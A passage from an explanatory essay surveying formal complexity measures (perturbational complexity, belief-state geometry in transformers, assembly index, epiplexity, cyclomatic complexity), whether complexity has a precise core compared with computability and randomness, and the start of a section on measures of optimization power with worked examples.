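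PCI doesn't depend on a settled theory of consciousness either. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* notes that researchers often justify it by integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integration. But PCI was validated against the reports of the 150 people in the benchmark group, and those reports would stand even if the theory were false. The validation doesn't carry over to other questions, however. Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, used PCI-ST to study people with early Alzheimer's disease, and Neuroscience News reports that they scored lower than healthy older adults. These people are awake and can talk, so their lower scores must mean something other than a loss of consciousness.

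### Causal states inside transformers

Researchers have used computational mechanics, the theory of causal states, to explain what neural networks learn. Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, learn by predicting the next symbol in a text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what a transformer must keep track of to predict well.

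They trained small transformers on the output of sources with known hidden states. An ideal observer of such a source holds a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and updates it with every symbol:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting symbol *x* while moving from each state to each other state. Dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**, the total probability of seeing *x*, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

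One of their examples is a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who knows the pattern but starts at an unknown point in it gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. So the next symbol is a random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, and the observer now knows the position exactly. Like causal states, these beliefs group pasts by what they imply about the future, but each belief is also a point in a geometric space, which is a triangle when there are three hidden states.

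For a source called Mess3, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers that represented each symbol in the network's final layer. Using linear regression, they found a plane in this 64-dimensional space that matched the beliefs, and plotting the network's activity on it reproduced the fractal.

A regression on 64 numbers can find patterns that aren't there, so the controls are important. The fractal appeared gradually during training, so it wasn't built into the network. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. Shuffling which belief went with which input made the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

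They also tested whether the network keeps information it doesn't need to predict the next symbol. Another source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this source can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The beliefs were spread across several layers. The final layer did not contain them all, which makes sense because it only has to produce the next symbol.

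In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, including Shai, studied how transformers calculate these beliefs. The formula above handles symbols one at a time, but a transformer processes them in parallel. They found that its first layer computes a constrained version of the update, which later layers refine. The same year, Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai trained networks on sources that no model with finitely many ordinary hidden states can reproduce, though a small model using the mathematics of quantum theory can. The networks learned the small model, which shows that a network may represent the past more compactly than any way of sorting pasts into groups. The theorem that causal states use the least memory still holds, because it only compares such sortings.

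In all this work, the useful part of the theory was the set of states and their arrangement. The researchers did not use statistical complexity, the single number calculated from those states. The main limitation is that they knew the sources because they had written them. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary English, so running the same regression on a commercial language model would require first guessing what those states are.

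### Predicting which networks generalise

Machine-learning researchers have long hoped to use complexity to predict which networks will generalise, that is, do nearly as well on new data as on their training data. The reasoning resembles Rissanen's. A simple model that fits the data has probably found a real pattern, while a very complicated one may have memorised the examples. But researchers can measure a trained network's complexity in many ways, including by its number of parameters, the size of its weights, and its sharpness, which is how much its errors increase when the weights change slightly.

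In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues at Google compared more than 40 complexity measures. They trained over 10,000 image-recognition networks, systematically varying settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and checked whether each measure ranked the networks by how well they generalised. Measures based on sharpness did best. Several based on the size of the weights did badly, and a classical measure that grows with the number of parameters tended to rank the networks in reverse, because larger networks tended to generalise better.

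Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues re-examined the question in 2020 and were much less encouraged. They argued that a measure that explains generalisation should work whichever setting one changes, not just on average. They compared networks that differed in one setting and checked whether each measure correctly predicted which network generalised better. Some measures did well on average, but every one of them failed completely for some kind of change.

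Laurent Dinh and colleagues had described a further problem with sharpness in 2017. In a common type of network, one can multiply all the weights in one layer by ten and divide those in the next by ten without changing any output. The network generalises exactly as before, but its sharpness can change enormously. Thermodynamic depth has a very similar problem, because it depends on an arbitrary list of states. Rescaling doesn't affect some versions of sharpness, but when Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these on modern networks in 2023, they found that sharpness mostly followed training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks did better on unfamiliar kinds of data.

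A clear task and numbers that anyone can calculate did not produce a reliable measure, but they did let researchers find out within a year that the most promising candidates were fragile. No one has managed a comparable test of the claim that a genome is deeper than a gas.

### The assembly index

Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, and Sara Walker, a physicist at Arizona State University, have proposed a measure called the assembly index for finding signs of life. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. For example, ABRACADABRA takes seven steps. Joining four letters into ABRA takes three, adding C, A and D takes three more, and adding a second copy of ABRA takes one. Without reuse it would take ten. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds.

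The idea is that a molecule with a high index is very unlikely to form by chance in large numbers, so if there are many identical copies, something such as a living cell must have been making them. In 2021 Cronin's group estimated the index using mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules into fragments, and tested samples that included living material, minerals and a meteorite. Only samples from living things contained molecules with an index above about 15.

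A later paper in *Nature* combined the index with the number of copies:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1)/N

where *aᵢ* is the assembly index of the *i*th kind of object, *nᵢ* is how many copies of it there are, and *N* is the total number of objects. An object that occurs only once adds nothing. This matters because the index alone has the same weakness as algorithmic complexity. A billion ones can be built in a few dozen steps by repeated doubling, but a billion coin flips would take tens of millions. The flips would score far higher than the ones, yet nobody should expect to find a second copy of them.

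Hector Zenil and colleagues objected that the index is equivalent to an existing compression method, Lempel-Ziv, that it therefore only approximates algorithmic complexity, and that, contrary to the *Nature* paper's claim, it doesn't explain selection or evolution. They also reported that ordinary compression programs separated the living from the non-living samples at least as well as the index did. Cronin, Walker and colleagues replied with examples that the index and standard compression methods rank differently. They added that finding the shortest construction is a much harder computational problem than running Lempel-Ziv, and that the theory is about objects that exist in many copies, whereas compression doesn't take the number of copies into account.

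Older results in computer science settle much of this for strings. The assembly index is essentially the size of the smallest grammar that generates a string, which compression researchers had studied for years. Up to a constant factor, it is at least the number of phrases in a form of Lempel-Ziv compression, and it exceeds that number by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. The two measures are therefore closely related, though not identical, and Zenil's group was right that the assembly index is less new than it was made to sound.

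That doesn't decide whether it can detect life, since a compression measure could be a good detector, as PCI shows. Its reliability depends more on how often lifeless chemistry produces large numbers of molecules above the threshold. In 2024 Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated that some large mineral ions, which can form without life, have indices well above 15. Defenders of the theory can reply that nobody has measured these ions in the way the test requires. But the threshold came from a limited set of samples from Earth and one or two meteorites, and there is no confirmed life from beyond Earth to test it on.

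### Epiplexity

A measure from January 2026 takes up the problem that sophistication, with its unlimited computing time, left unsolved. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu, Yiding Jiang and others, adds a time limit. Let *P\** be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among all programs that can calculate the probability of the data *X*, and generate samples of it, within *T* steps. The length of *P\** is the epiplexity of *X*, the structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The other term, evaluated for *P\**, is the time-bounded entropy, or what still looks random to that observer. This is the minimum description length formula again, but Rissanen used it to choose a model for given data, and here the purpose is to choose data for a given amount of computing.

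The time limit makes a large difference for pseudorandom numbers, which a short program produces from a short starting key. A billion such bits may have an algorithmic complexity of only a few thousand bits. But if the generator is secure, no reasonably fast program can tell its output from coin flips. The paper proves that in that case the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly a billion bits and its epiplexity is close to zero.

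No one can search through all programs, so the researchers train neural networks instead and estimate how much information ends up in the weights. The simplest method uses the loss, which is the number of bits the network needs to encode each new piece of data. The loss falls as the network learns, and the estimate is the sum of how far it lies above its final value at each step. If the loss is two bits above its final value for each of the first million symbols, and stays at that final value afterward, the estimate is two million bits. The loss never falls on pure noise and falls almost at once on a very simple pattern, so both score low. This method is a heuristic. A more rigorous one trains a second network on samples generated by the first, but takes two to ten times as long. The simple method usually gives values several times larger, though the two rank similar kinds of data in much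 the same way.

One test of this used rows of cells that follow simple rules, like Rule 110. A network received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 gave low entropy and low epiplexity, since its patterns are easy to predict. Rule 30 gave high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54, which produces small moving shapes that collide in regular ways, gave high epiplexity. All three rules would have low sophistication, because their programs are about equally short.

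Giving the observer more computing power can reduce the measured structure. In another experiment with Rule 54, networks learned more about the moving shapes as their computing budgets grew. Beyond a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps one by one did better, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because the network had learned the short rule and no longer needed the shapes.

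In the most useful test, the researchers trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. The second format is harder, because the network has to work out the moves from the position, and it had higher epiplexity. After further training on other chess tasks, the two networks solved puzzles equally well, but the one trained on the harder format was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Since only the order of the data differed, this is fairly good evidence that epiplexity measures something that transfers to new tasks, though it is only one comparison.

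The paper also finds the most epiplexity in text, less in chess games, and the least in images, where over 99% of the information looks random. This ranking fits with how training on text helps with a wide range of other tasks, while training on images usually doesn't. But this difference was already known before the measurement, and text differs from images in many other ways. The researchers warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on any particular task, because the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to it.

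The theoretical results are also much weaker than the experimental ones. Assuming that a certain kind of secure encryption is possible, the paper proves that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a billion bits, that logarithm is only about 30, far less than the epiplexity the experiments suggest for real data.

By July 2026, *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) had applied the measure to markets. It argues that a risk model given only the results of a financial crisis simulation can learn something from them, even if the simulation is fully deterministic, but that the epiplexity may vanish if the model is also given the simulator's code. This follows from the definition of epiplexity, and a harder test would be whether data with high financial epiplexity lead to better forecasts.

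### Measures that were adopted and explained little

Compression, model selection and PCI each had a stated task, a quantity people could compute, and a check independent of the measure. Simpler measures can also meet these conditions. Wiesner and Ladyman describe two uses of Shannon entropy, H, that don't depend on it being a good definition of complexity. Ecologists convert it into a number of species by calculating 2ᴴ. A habitat where one species makes up 90% of the animals and another makes up 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so it is about as diverse as one with 1.4 equally common species. In the other use, researchers recorded a neuron in a fly's visual system and used the fall in entropy when the fly saw an image to measure how much less disordered the neuron's signals had become.

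A measure can meet the first two conditions and still add very little if a simpler number would work as well. This is a concern for brain recordings made without a magnetic pulse. After a brain injury, much of the change in the complexity of these recordings comes from a shift in the balance between slow and fast activity, which researchers can measure directly.

The best-known example comes from software engineering. In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity, which for a single routine is the number of yes-or-no decisions in it plus one. It is quick to compute, many programming tools report it, and some teams reject any routine that scores above 10. People have used it to predict which code will be expensive to maintain or full of errors. But longer routines tend to contain more decisions, and Martin Shepperd reviewed the evidence in 1988 and concluded that for much software the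 measure was only a stand-in for the number of lines, which was often a better predictor. Cyclomatic complexity works much better for a narrower purpose that McCabe also intended, which is calculating how many tests are needed to cover the independent paths through a routine.

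## Whether many definitions show that a concept has no precise core

Programmers can use cyclomatic complexity to work out how many tests a routine needs without agreeing on what "complexity" means. Successes like this leave open whether complexity has a precise core, a single exact definition that independent attempts arrive at and that does what people wanted. According to the argument from complexity, half a century of disagreement shows that it has none.

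A long list of rival definitions can arise in at least three ways. The field may be immature, and nobody has found the right definition yet. The word may be ambiguous, with several exact concepts sharing one name. Or the concept may have no precise core. If each explanation would produce a long list nine times out of ten, seeing the list does not change their relative probabilities.

How the definitions disagree is better evidence than how many there are. If the field is immature, the definitions should converge over time. If the word is ambiguous, they should fall into groups that agree internally but not with each other. If the concept has no precise core, rankings should keep changing with arbitrary choices, however carefully people define their terms.

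### Four answers about complexity

Lloyd's comparison with electromagnetism treats complexity research as an immature field. Unifying the field wouldn't require every measure to give the same number. Maxwell's equations keep electric and magnetic fields as separate quantities and describe how each depends on the other. By that standard, complexity research already has some small unifications. Crypticity exactly equals the difference between statistical complexity and excess entropy. Sophistication, effective complexity and rescaled depth nearly agree, though only on a scale where almost every physical object counts as simple.

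Shalizi's lecture slides *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010) give a reason to doubt that unification will go much further. They separate the difficulty of describing a system (in bits) from the difficulty of learning that description from data (in samples) and of computing with it (in operations). Shalizi considers the three nearly independent. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator has a short description and runs quickly, but nobody can feasibly learn its key from its output. A record of a billion coin flips has a very long description but takes almost no computing to reproduce. So no general formula could derive one kind of difficulty from another. Researchers also disagree on how to sort the measures. Shalizi lists thermodynamic depth under description, while Lloyd told The Jim Rutt Show that it measures the physical resources that went into making a thing.

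Another answer is that one measure deserves the name "complexity" and the others measure something else. Gell-Mann and Lloyd thought this of effective complexity, at least in ordinary usage. But Lloyd's later examples show that effective complexity depends on which details are considered important. For a car, it is the length of the blueprints and manufacturing instructions for a car that does its job. These must specify an alloy that doesn't rust, but not the position of each atom. An engineer with a written specification can work with this definition. For a bacterium, one first has to say where it lives and what it has to do there. An ecologist and a biochemist would keep different details, so they would get different numbers for the same bacterium without either making a mistake.

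Statistical complexity has a better claim to be objective because of its uniqueness theorem, and Ladyman and Wiesner once argued that it best captures the order that complex systems produce. But it can jump when a process barely changes. A fair coin has a statistical complexity of zero. Suppose instead that each flip has a 50.1% chance of repeating the one before. The last flip now slightly changes the forecast, so there are two causal states, each occupied half the time, and the statistical complexity is one bit. It would still be one bit at 50.0000001%. The excess entropy at 50.1% is only about three millionths of a bit, which fits the size of the change much better.

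Among sources with a given number of causal states, statistical complexity is also highest for those that spend equal time in each state. A source that repeatedly counts from 1 to 1,000 does this, so by this measure no source with 1,000 causal states is more complex. That result is reasonable for a measure of memory but odd for a measure of complexity.

Wiesner and Ladyman once favoured a single measure of complexity, but now describe complexity as a collection of features and hold that any measure captures only some aspect of it. On their account, every complex system has many elements, many interactions, disorder and feedback, and is out of equilibrium because it is open to its surroundings. It also has at least one feature that these conditions can produce, such as self-organisation, nested structure, adaptive behaviour or memory.

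Some of these features have no measure at all. Nobody measures feedback directly, for example, so researchers build it into a model and check whether the model fits. A standard model of *x* rabbits and *y* foxes is

dx/dt = Ax − Bxy

dy/dt = −Cy + Dxy

where *A* is the growth rate of the rabbits, *C* is the rate at which foxes die out without food, and *B* and *D* describe the effect of hunting on each population. If *B* or *D* is zero, one population no longer affects the other and there is no feedback. If real populations rise and fall as the full model predicts, that suggests feedback.

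Treating complexity as a collection of features explains many of the disagreements. Entropy rate is high for coin flips and zero for a long cycle, while statistical complexity ranks them the other way round. This is because entropy rate measures disorder and statistical complexity measures memory. But people can still disagree about which features belong in the collection. For instance, the two-dimensional magnet in Feldman and colleagues' survey was at equilibrium even where it had the most structure, yet Wiesner and Ladyman count many materials of this kind as complex. They could reply that a magnet is open because it exchanges heat with its surroundings, but openness in this sense doesn't distinguish it from a cup of tea at room temperature.

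The harshest answer is that most of the measures are empty. Shalizi credits Landauer with calling most of them "conspicuously vacuous". Landauer's original 1988 remark, reproduced in the notebook *Complexity Measures*, made an exception for thermodynamic depth. That turned out to be a poor choice, because the measure depends so much on the list of states. Lempel-Ziv complexity, already twelve years old at the time, has been far more useful.

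In support of the sceptics, Chu (2008) argues in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity* that a measure of complexity has to match the concept. Being measurable isn't enough, because anyone who can measure heat *Q* and temperature *T* can also measure Q²√T, which is unlikely to reveal anything. Biologists can check definitions of life for misclassified cases because they broadly agree on which things are alive. For complexity, Chu sees agreement only on trivial comparisons, such as between cats and screwdrivers. Another criterion couldn't replace this agreement, because it would have to contain the true notion of complexity, and checking that would require a further criterion, and so on without end.

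To illustrate the problem, Chu uses a measure that Christoph Adami and colleagues designed for evolving organisms. It is meant to measure how much information organisms have about their environment, and in practice researchers estimate it from the similarity of the genomes in a population. A bacterium and a self-copying computer program could both get the highest possible score, and it isn't clear that this would make them equally complex. The measure also doesn't apply to a jumbo jet, which has no genome.

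If the argument about endless criteria were sound, nobody could have found the right definition of computation. But mathematicians found it in the 1930s without a criterion that already contained the answer, because the agreement of several very different definitions was evidence that they were right.

Chu's point about the shortage of agreed cases is stronger, although there are more of them than Chu allows. Shalizi's slides list low scores for both simple regular patterns and coin flips as desirable in a measure, and few researchers would object. Those two cases are enough to reject entropy and algorithmic complexity as measures of organisation. The disagreement is mostly about the complex end of the scale. Chu quotes the biologist Daniel McShea, who thought it seemed impossible in principle to say whether a human is more complex overall than a trilobite. McShea instead counted things like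 functional parts and levels of nesting. Chu recommends using such proxies and keeping "complexity" as an informal word, hoping that the results may eventually lead to a consensus.

### Concepts that split

Philosophers of science have found the same pattern in many other fields and call it conceptual fragmentation. A word everybody assumed had one meaning turns out to have several, none of them best for every purpose. Hydrogen chloride is an acid because it gives up a hydrogen ion in water. Boron trifluoride has no hydrogen, but it is an acid under a broader definition because it accepts a pair of electrons. Similarly, biologists who define a species as a group that interbreeds need another definition, such as one based on common descent, for organisms that reproduce without sex.

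Definitions tend to multiply gradually. Somebody proposes a definition along with a case it handles well, and critics find counterexamples. After several rounds, people stop looking for a definition that covers every case and keep the ones that are useful. Meanwhile, researchers keep discovering things that only partly resemble those the word first applied to.

Family resemblance is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the things a word covers, such as games, may have overlapping similarities but no single feature common to all. Wiesner and Ladyman's account fits this idea only partly, because it also lists conditions that every complex system must meet. Explication is Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that is more useful for some purpose, even if it fits ordinary usage less closely. A word can have several good explications, and Carnap thought that "probability"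 needed two, one for how strongly evidence supports a claim and one for long-run frequency. Algorithmic complexity and statistical complexity could likewise both be good explications without either being the definition of complexity.

Some philosophers recommend avoiding a word with several distinct meanings wherever an argument depends on what it means. Materials scientists, for example, can say that a metal resists scratching, or that it resists denting, instead of calling it hard. The argument from complexity would benefit from dropping the word "complexity", because its conclusion would then become separate claims about description length, computing time, memory and so on. At least one of these, the claim about description length, is false.

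*What Eliminative Materialism Isn’t* (Ramsey) also distinguishes giving up a category from denying that the things in it exist. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, but nobody concluded that the objects called jade didn't exist.

The same philosophers cite a long list of fragmented concepts as evidence that most scientific concepts will probably fragment. But the list includes only concepts that split, so it can't show how many stay whole.

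### Computability

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. Proving that no such procedure exists required an exact definition of "mechanical procedure". Alonzo Church proposed one based on a notation for functions called the lambda calculus. Kurt Gödel, building on an idea of Jacques Herbrand's, suggested functions defined by systems of equations, and Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

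These definitions look nothing alike, but within a few years mathematicians proved that they pick out exactly the same functions. The proofs translate one definition into another. A Turing machine can carry out the steps of the lambda calculus, and a lambda expression can represent a machine's tape and rules. The equivalence has no logarithmic margin, unlike the theorems about sophistication and depth.

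Most changes to the machine, such as extra tapes, a larger alphabet or a coin to flip, may make it faster but don't let it compute any new functions either. Franklin and Porter (2019), in *Key Developments in Algorithmic Randomness*, mention four formal versions of computability and don't choose between them, because the choice doesn't affect what follows.

Some changes do affect what the machine can compute. For example, it can no longer compute some functions if the number of times each loop repeats must be set before the loop starts. But this restriction abandons part of the original idea, since a person following a procedure can keep going until they get a result.

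Agreement between the definitions wasn't enough to convince everybody. Gödel doubted Church's proposal and accepted it only after Turing analysed what a person can do with pencil and paper. The theorems prove that the formal definitions agree with one another. The Church–Turing thesis is the separate claim that they also match the informal idea of a procedure. It rests on arguments like Turing's and on the fact that nobody has found a counterexample.

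### Randomness

Randomness is a closer comparison, because it has a widely accepted definition and also many rival ones. Mathematicians wanted to define which infinite sequences of zeros and ones could pass as the results of fair coin flips. *Randomness* (Khrennikov, 2015) describes three approaches, based on unpredictability, typicality and incompressibility.

In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence of coin flips is random if no rule for choosing which flips to bet on improves a gambler's chances. Church later limited the rules to those a computer could follow. But Jean Ville showed that for any countable list of such rules, there is a sequence in which none of them helps the gambler, even though the ones never fall behind the zeros. With a real coin, each side would keep overtaking the other. Ville suggested instead that a random sequence should have every property that coin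 flips have with probability one. No sequence can meet this definition if it is taken literally. A coin has probability zero of producing any particular infinite sequence, so being different from that sequence is a property that coin flips have with probability one, and the sequence itself lacks it.

Per Martin-Löf solved this in 1966 by allowing only tests that a computer can carry out. A test is a program that, for each level *m* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, lists starting blocks to reject. The chance that a fair coin produces one of the blocks at level *m* must be at most 2⁻ᵐ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains that a sequence fails the test if every level rejects one of its starting blocks. For example, a test might check whether the second flip repeats the first, the fourth repeats the third, and so on. At level *m* it rejects any sequence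 whose first *m* pairs all match, and the chance of such a match is exactly 2⁻ᵐ.

One test can do the work of all the others. Number the tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let level *m* of the combined test reject whatever test *e* rejects at level *m* + *e* + 1. The total probability is at most

2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺²⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺³⁾ + … = 2⁻ᵐ

so the combination is itself a valid test, and a sequence that passes it passes every other test too. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes.

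Incompressibility had to be repaired before it gave the same answer. Kolmogorov's idea was that no starting block of a random sequence should have a program much shorter than itself, but Martin-Löf proved that no infinite sequence meets this requirement. Suppose a sequence of coin flips begins with 111101000. With an extra 1 in front, this is the number 1,000 in binary. A program that stores the next 1,000 flips as data can count them, write the count in binary, and drop the leading 1 to recover the first nine flips. It therefore prints 1,009 flips from 1,000 bits of data and some fixed instructions. Starting with a longer block saves more, and for every sequence the saving eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

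The repair is to require programs that mark their own end, so that their length gives no free information. With *K* for the length of the shortest program of this kind, a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is some constant *c* such that for every *n*,

K(first n bits) ≥ n − c

Unpredictability picks out the same sequences if gamblers can vary their stakes. A fair betting strategy that starts with one dollar has at most a 2⁻ᵐ chance of ever reaching 2ᵐ dollars, so the starting blocks at which it does so can serve as level *m* of a test. Starting blocks that compress by at least *m* bits are also rare enough to form a test. One can also convert tests back into short programs and betting strategies, provided that the strategies include ones whose winnings a computer can only approximate from below. So all three approaches pick out exactly the same sequences. The approaches weren't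 fully independent, since a talk by Kolmogorov had inspired Martin-Löf, but they started from very different ideas.

Yet there are many other definitions of randomness. Claus-Peter Schnorr objected that Martin-Löf allowed too many tests, including some for which a computer cannot calculate the probability that a given level rejects a sequence. Requiring this probability to be computable leaves fewer tests, so more sequences count as random. Giving the computer answers to the halting problem allows more tests, which rule out more sequences. For example, the binary digits of Gregory Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops, are Martin-Löf random, but a computer with those answers can calculate all the digits and so reject them. Many of the definitions are nested in a hierarchy from weaker to stronger, which Vermeeren (2013) studies.

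Franklin and Porter explain why there are so many definitions of randomness. The original aim was to provide a foundation for probability theory, but newer work no longer depends on that aim. Once Martin-Löf's definition had proved robust, it was natural to change one technical detail at a time and see whether the result was equivalent, and often it wasn't. Researchers typically take a variant seriously only if it has several equivalent forms, fits well with computability theory, or explains something in ordinary mathematics. For example, Vasco Brattka, Joseph Miller and André Nies proved that a variant called computable randomness describes exactly the points at which every computable increasing function has a slope.

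So most of the variant definitions of randomness came after the concept had become precise, and partly because it had. New complexity measures, by contrast, have usually appeared because researchers were dissatisfied with the earlier ones. The disagreements are also far less serious for randomness. Complexity measures disagree even about how complex a typical sequence of coin flips is. But a fair coin produces, with probability one, a sequence that all the standard definitions of randomness count as random, so those definitions differ only over sequences that coins practically never produce.

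Agreement between definitions is also weaker evidence than it might appear. Schnorr's version of randomness has its own equivalent definitions in terms of betting and compression, so the three approaches agree on more than one notion of randomness. Christopher Porter concludes in a 2021 paper, listed on PhilArchive, that such equivalences are not evidence that the definitions capture the intuitive idea of randomness. Porter's 2012 thesis, *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness*, distinguishes two roles for a definition, solving problems within a theory of probability and identifying sequences that exemplify certain properties. One definition might be better at the first and another at the second.

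Hutter (2010), in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, is less sure that the matter is settled. Even if Martin-Löf's definition is the right one for infinite sequences, whether a finite string counts as random still depends on the choice of universal computer. Hutter considers finding a uniquely best computer the most important open problem in the field, and calls one serious attempt remarkable but failed. Hutter also suggests that looking for a single definition may be a mistake, because noise might just be the part of the data that is useless for the task.

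The history of randomness also gives a reason not to infer from long disagreement that a concept has no precise core. In 1960, more than forty years after von Mises's proposal, someone could have concluded from a series of failed definitions that randomness had no such core. That conclusion would have been premature, because Martin-Löf published a successful definition in 1966.

### Tests for a precise core

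The two cases suggest four signs that a concept has a precise core:

1. People who start from different ideas arrive at the same definition.
2. Small changes to the numbers in the definition don't change its results much.
3. The same is true of choices the definition leaves open, such as which computer to use.
4. The definition allows people to prove the things they wanted it for.

Computability has all four, and so does Martin-Löf randomness for infinite sequences. For example, the 2⁻ᵐ in the definition can be replaced by any other computable bound that shrinks to zero without changing which sequences pass. Schnorr's change did affect which sequences pass, because it altered what a computer must be able to calculate.

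Complexity measures do less well:

| Measure | Different ideas meet | Small changes in numbers | Open choices | Wanted theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic complexity | Yes | Little effect | Shift it by a constant | Yes, about information and randomness |
| Sophistication, effective complexity, rescaled depth | Nearly | Can remove most of the value | Little effect from the computer, more from added constraints | Some, but not for physical objects |
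| Statistical complexity | Partly | Can add a whole bit | Depends on what the instrument records | Yes, about prediction |
| Thermodynamic depth | No | Depends on the states | Can give any value | No, unless one adds causal states |

Algorithmic complexity comes closest to having a precise core. Its three inventors reached it independently, and Hutter notes that its many variants often differ only by a logarithmic term, though the choice of computer still matters for short strings. But the concept it makes precise is the information in a string, which is not what people mean when they call a bacterium complex.

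The measures of structure give a more mixed result. Sophistication, effective complexity and rescaled depth are nearly equal, which is real convergence, although the first two are versions of the same idea about two-part descriptions. But for some strings the value drops sharply when the significance level changes slightly. Those strings are artificial, so this alone wouldn't rule out a precise core, just as Ω doesn't undermine Martin-Löf randomness. The larger problem is that ordinary objects differ so little on these measures.

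An exact theorem supports statistical complexity, but the almost fair coin shows that the measure can change abruptly. Excess entropy, which many researchers have rediscovered, handles that example better. If one wants to measure memory and shared information, this part of the field looks much more like the study of randomness than like a failed search. But both quantities depend on the measuring instrument, and neither applies to a single genome.

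The pattern fits ambiguity best. The definitions form groups, theorems connect definitions within a group, and many of the disagreements between groups have clear reasons. The idea of a number that is low for crystals and gases and high for living things prompted much of the search, but no measure of it has all four signs. Perhaps nobody has found the right definition yet, or perhaps there isn't one, and we can't tell which from the number of failed attempts.

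## Formal definitions of goal-directedness and how they disagree

Most formal definitions of goal-directedness date from 2018 or later. Some score the result a system brings about, and others score how well a goal predicts what the system does. A few depend on how the system would behave if its surroundings changed.

### Optimization power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, proposed a measure of optimization power, meaning how far a system has pushed outcomes towards those ranked higher. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, the distribution of outcomes to expect if the system did not act or acted at random. The score of an outcome *x* is

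OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the probability under the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. The baseline chance of doing at least that well is 2/8, so the score is two bits. If an action can lead to several outcomes, its score is the average of theirs.

This measure uses only the order of the outcomes. Coming second out of three earns the same score whether second place is nearly as good as first or hardly better than last. Capturing such differences requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that a rational agent prefers the gamble with the higher average. But utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to all of them, or doubling them, doesn't change the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change a measure of optimization either.

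*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried subtracting the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then calculating what share of the baseline's average comes from outcomes at least as good as *x*. It also considered John Wentworth's way of turning utilities into bits, which gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximising utility is then the same as minimising a description length. But one extra unit of utility counts as one extra bit, so doubling the utilities doubles the supposed amount of optimisation.

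The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested counting the least disturbance that would have achieved as much. Disturbance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

which is the number of bits wasted, on average, by a code designed for *q* when the outcomes really follow *p*. Let *p* be the baseline and *a* the distribution of outcomes that the action produces. If the action raises average utility, its score is the smallest D(p‖q) among all distributions *q* with an average utility at least as high as that of *a*. If it lowers average utility, the score is minus the smallest D(a‖q) among those that do at least as well as the baseline. So an action that turns everything upside down earns little credit if a gentler change would have done as well.

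### Two actions and four scores

Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the baseline. Action A guarantees the middle outcome, and action B gives the worst or the best with equal probability.

Yudkowsky's measure assigns the worst outcome −log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the middle one −log₂(2/3) = 0.58 and the best −log₂(1/3) = 1.58. Action A therefore scores 0.58 and action B scores half of 1.58, or 0.79.

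Garrabrant's measure starts from average utilities, which are 3 for A, 2 for B and 7/3 for the baseline. For A:

1. Look for the distribution closest to the baseline that has an average utility of 3.
2. By the standard method for such problems, it divides each baseline probability by 1 + m(3 − u), where *u* is the outcome's utility and *m* makes the probabilities add up to one. Here *m* is 1/3, and the probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.
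3. The divergence is ⅓ log₂ 2 + ⅓ log₂ 1 + ⅓ log₂(2/3), so A scores +0.14.

Action B does worse than the baseline, so we look for the distribution closest to B that gets back to 7/3. Any probability on the middle outcome would take probability away from both of the others, so the closest distribution puts 5/12 on the worst outcome and 7/12 on the best. The divergence is ½ log₂(6/5) + ½ log₂(6/7), and B scores −0.02.

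| Measure | Action A | Action B | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Share of baseline utility | 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
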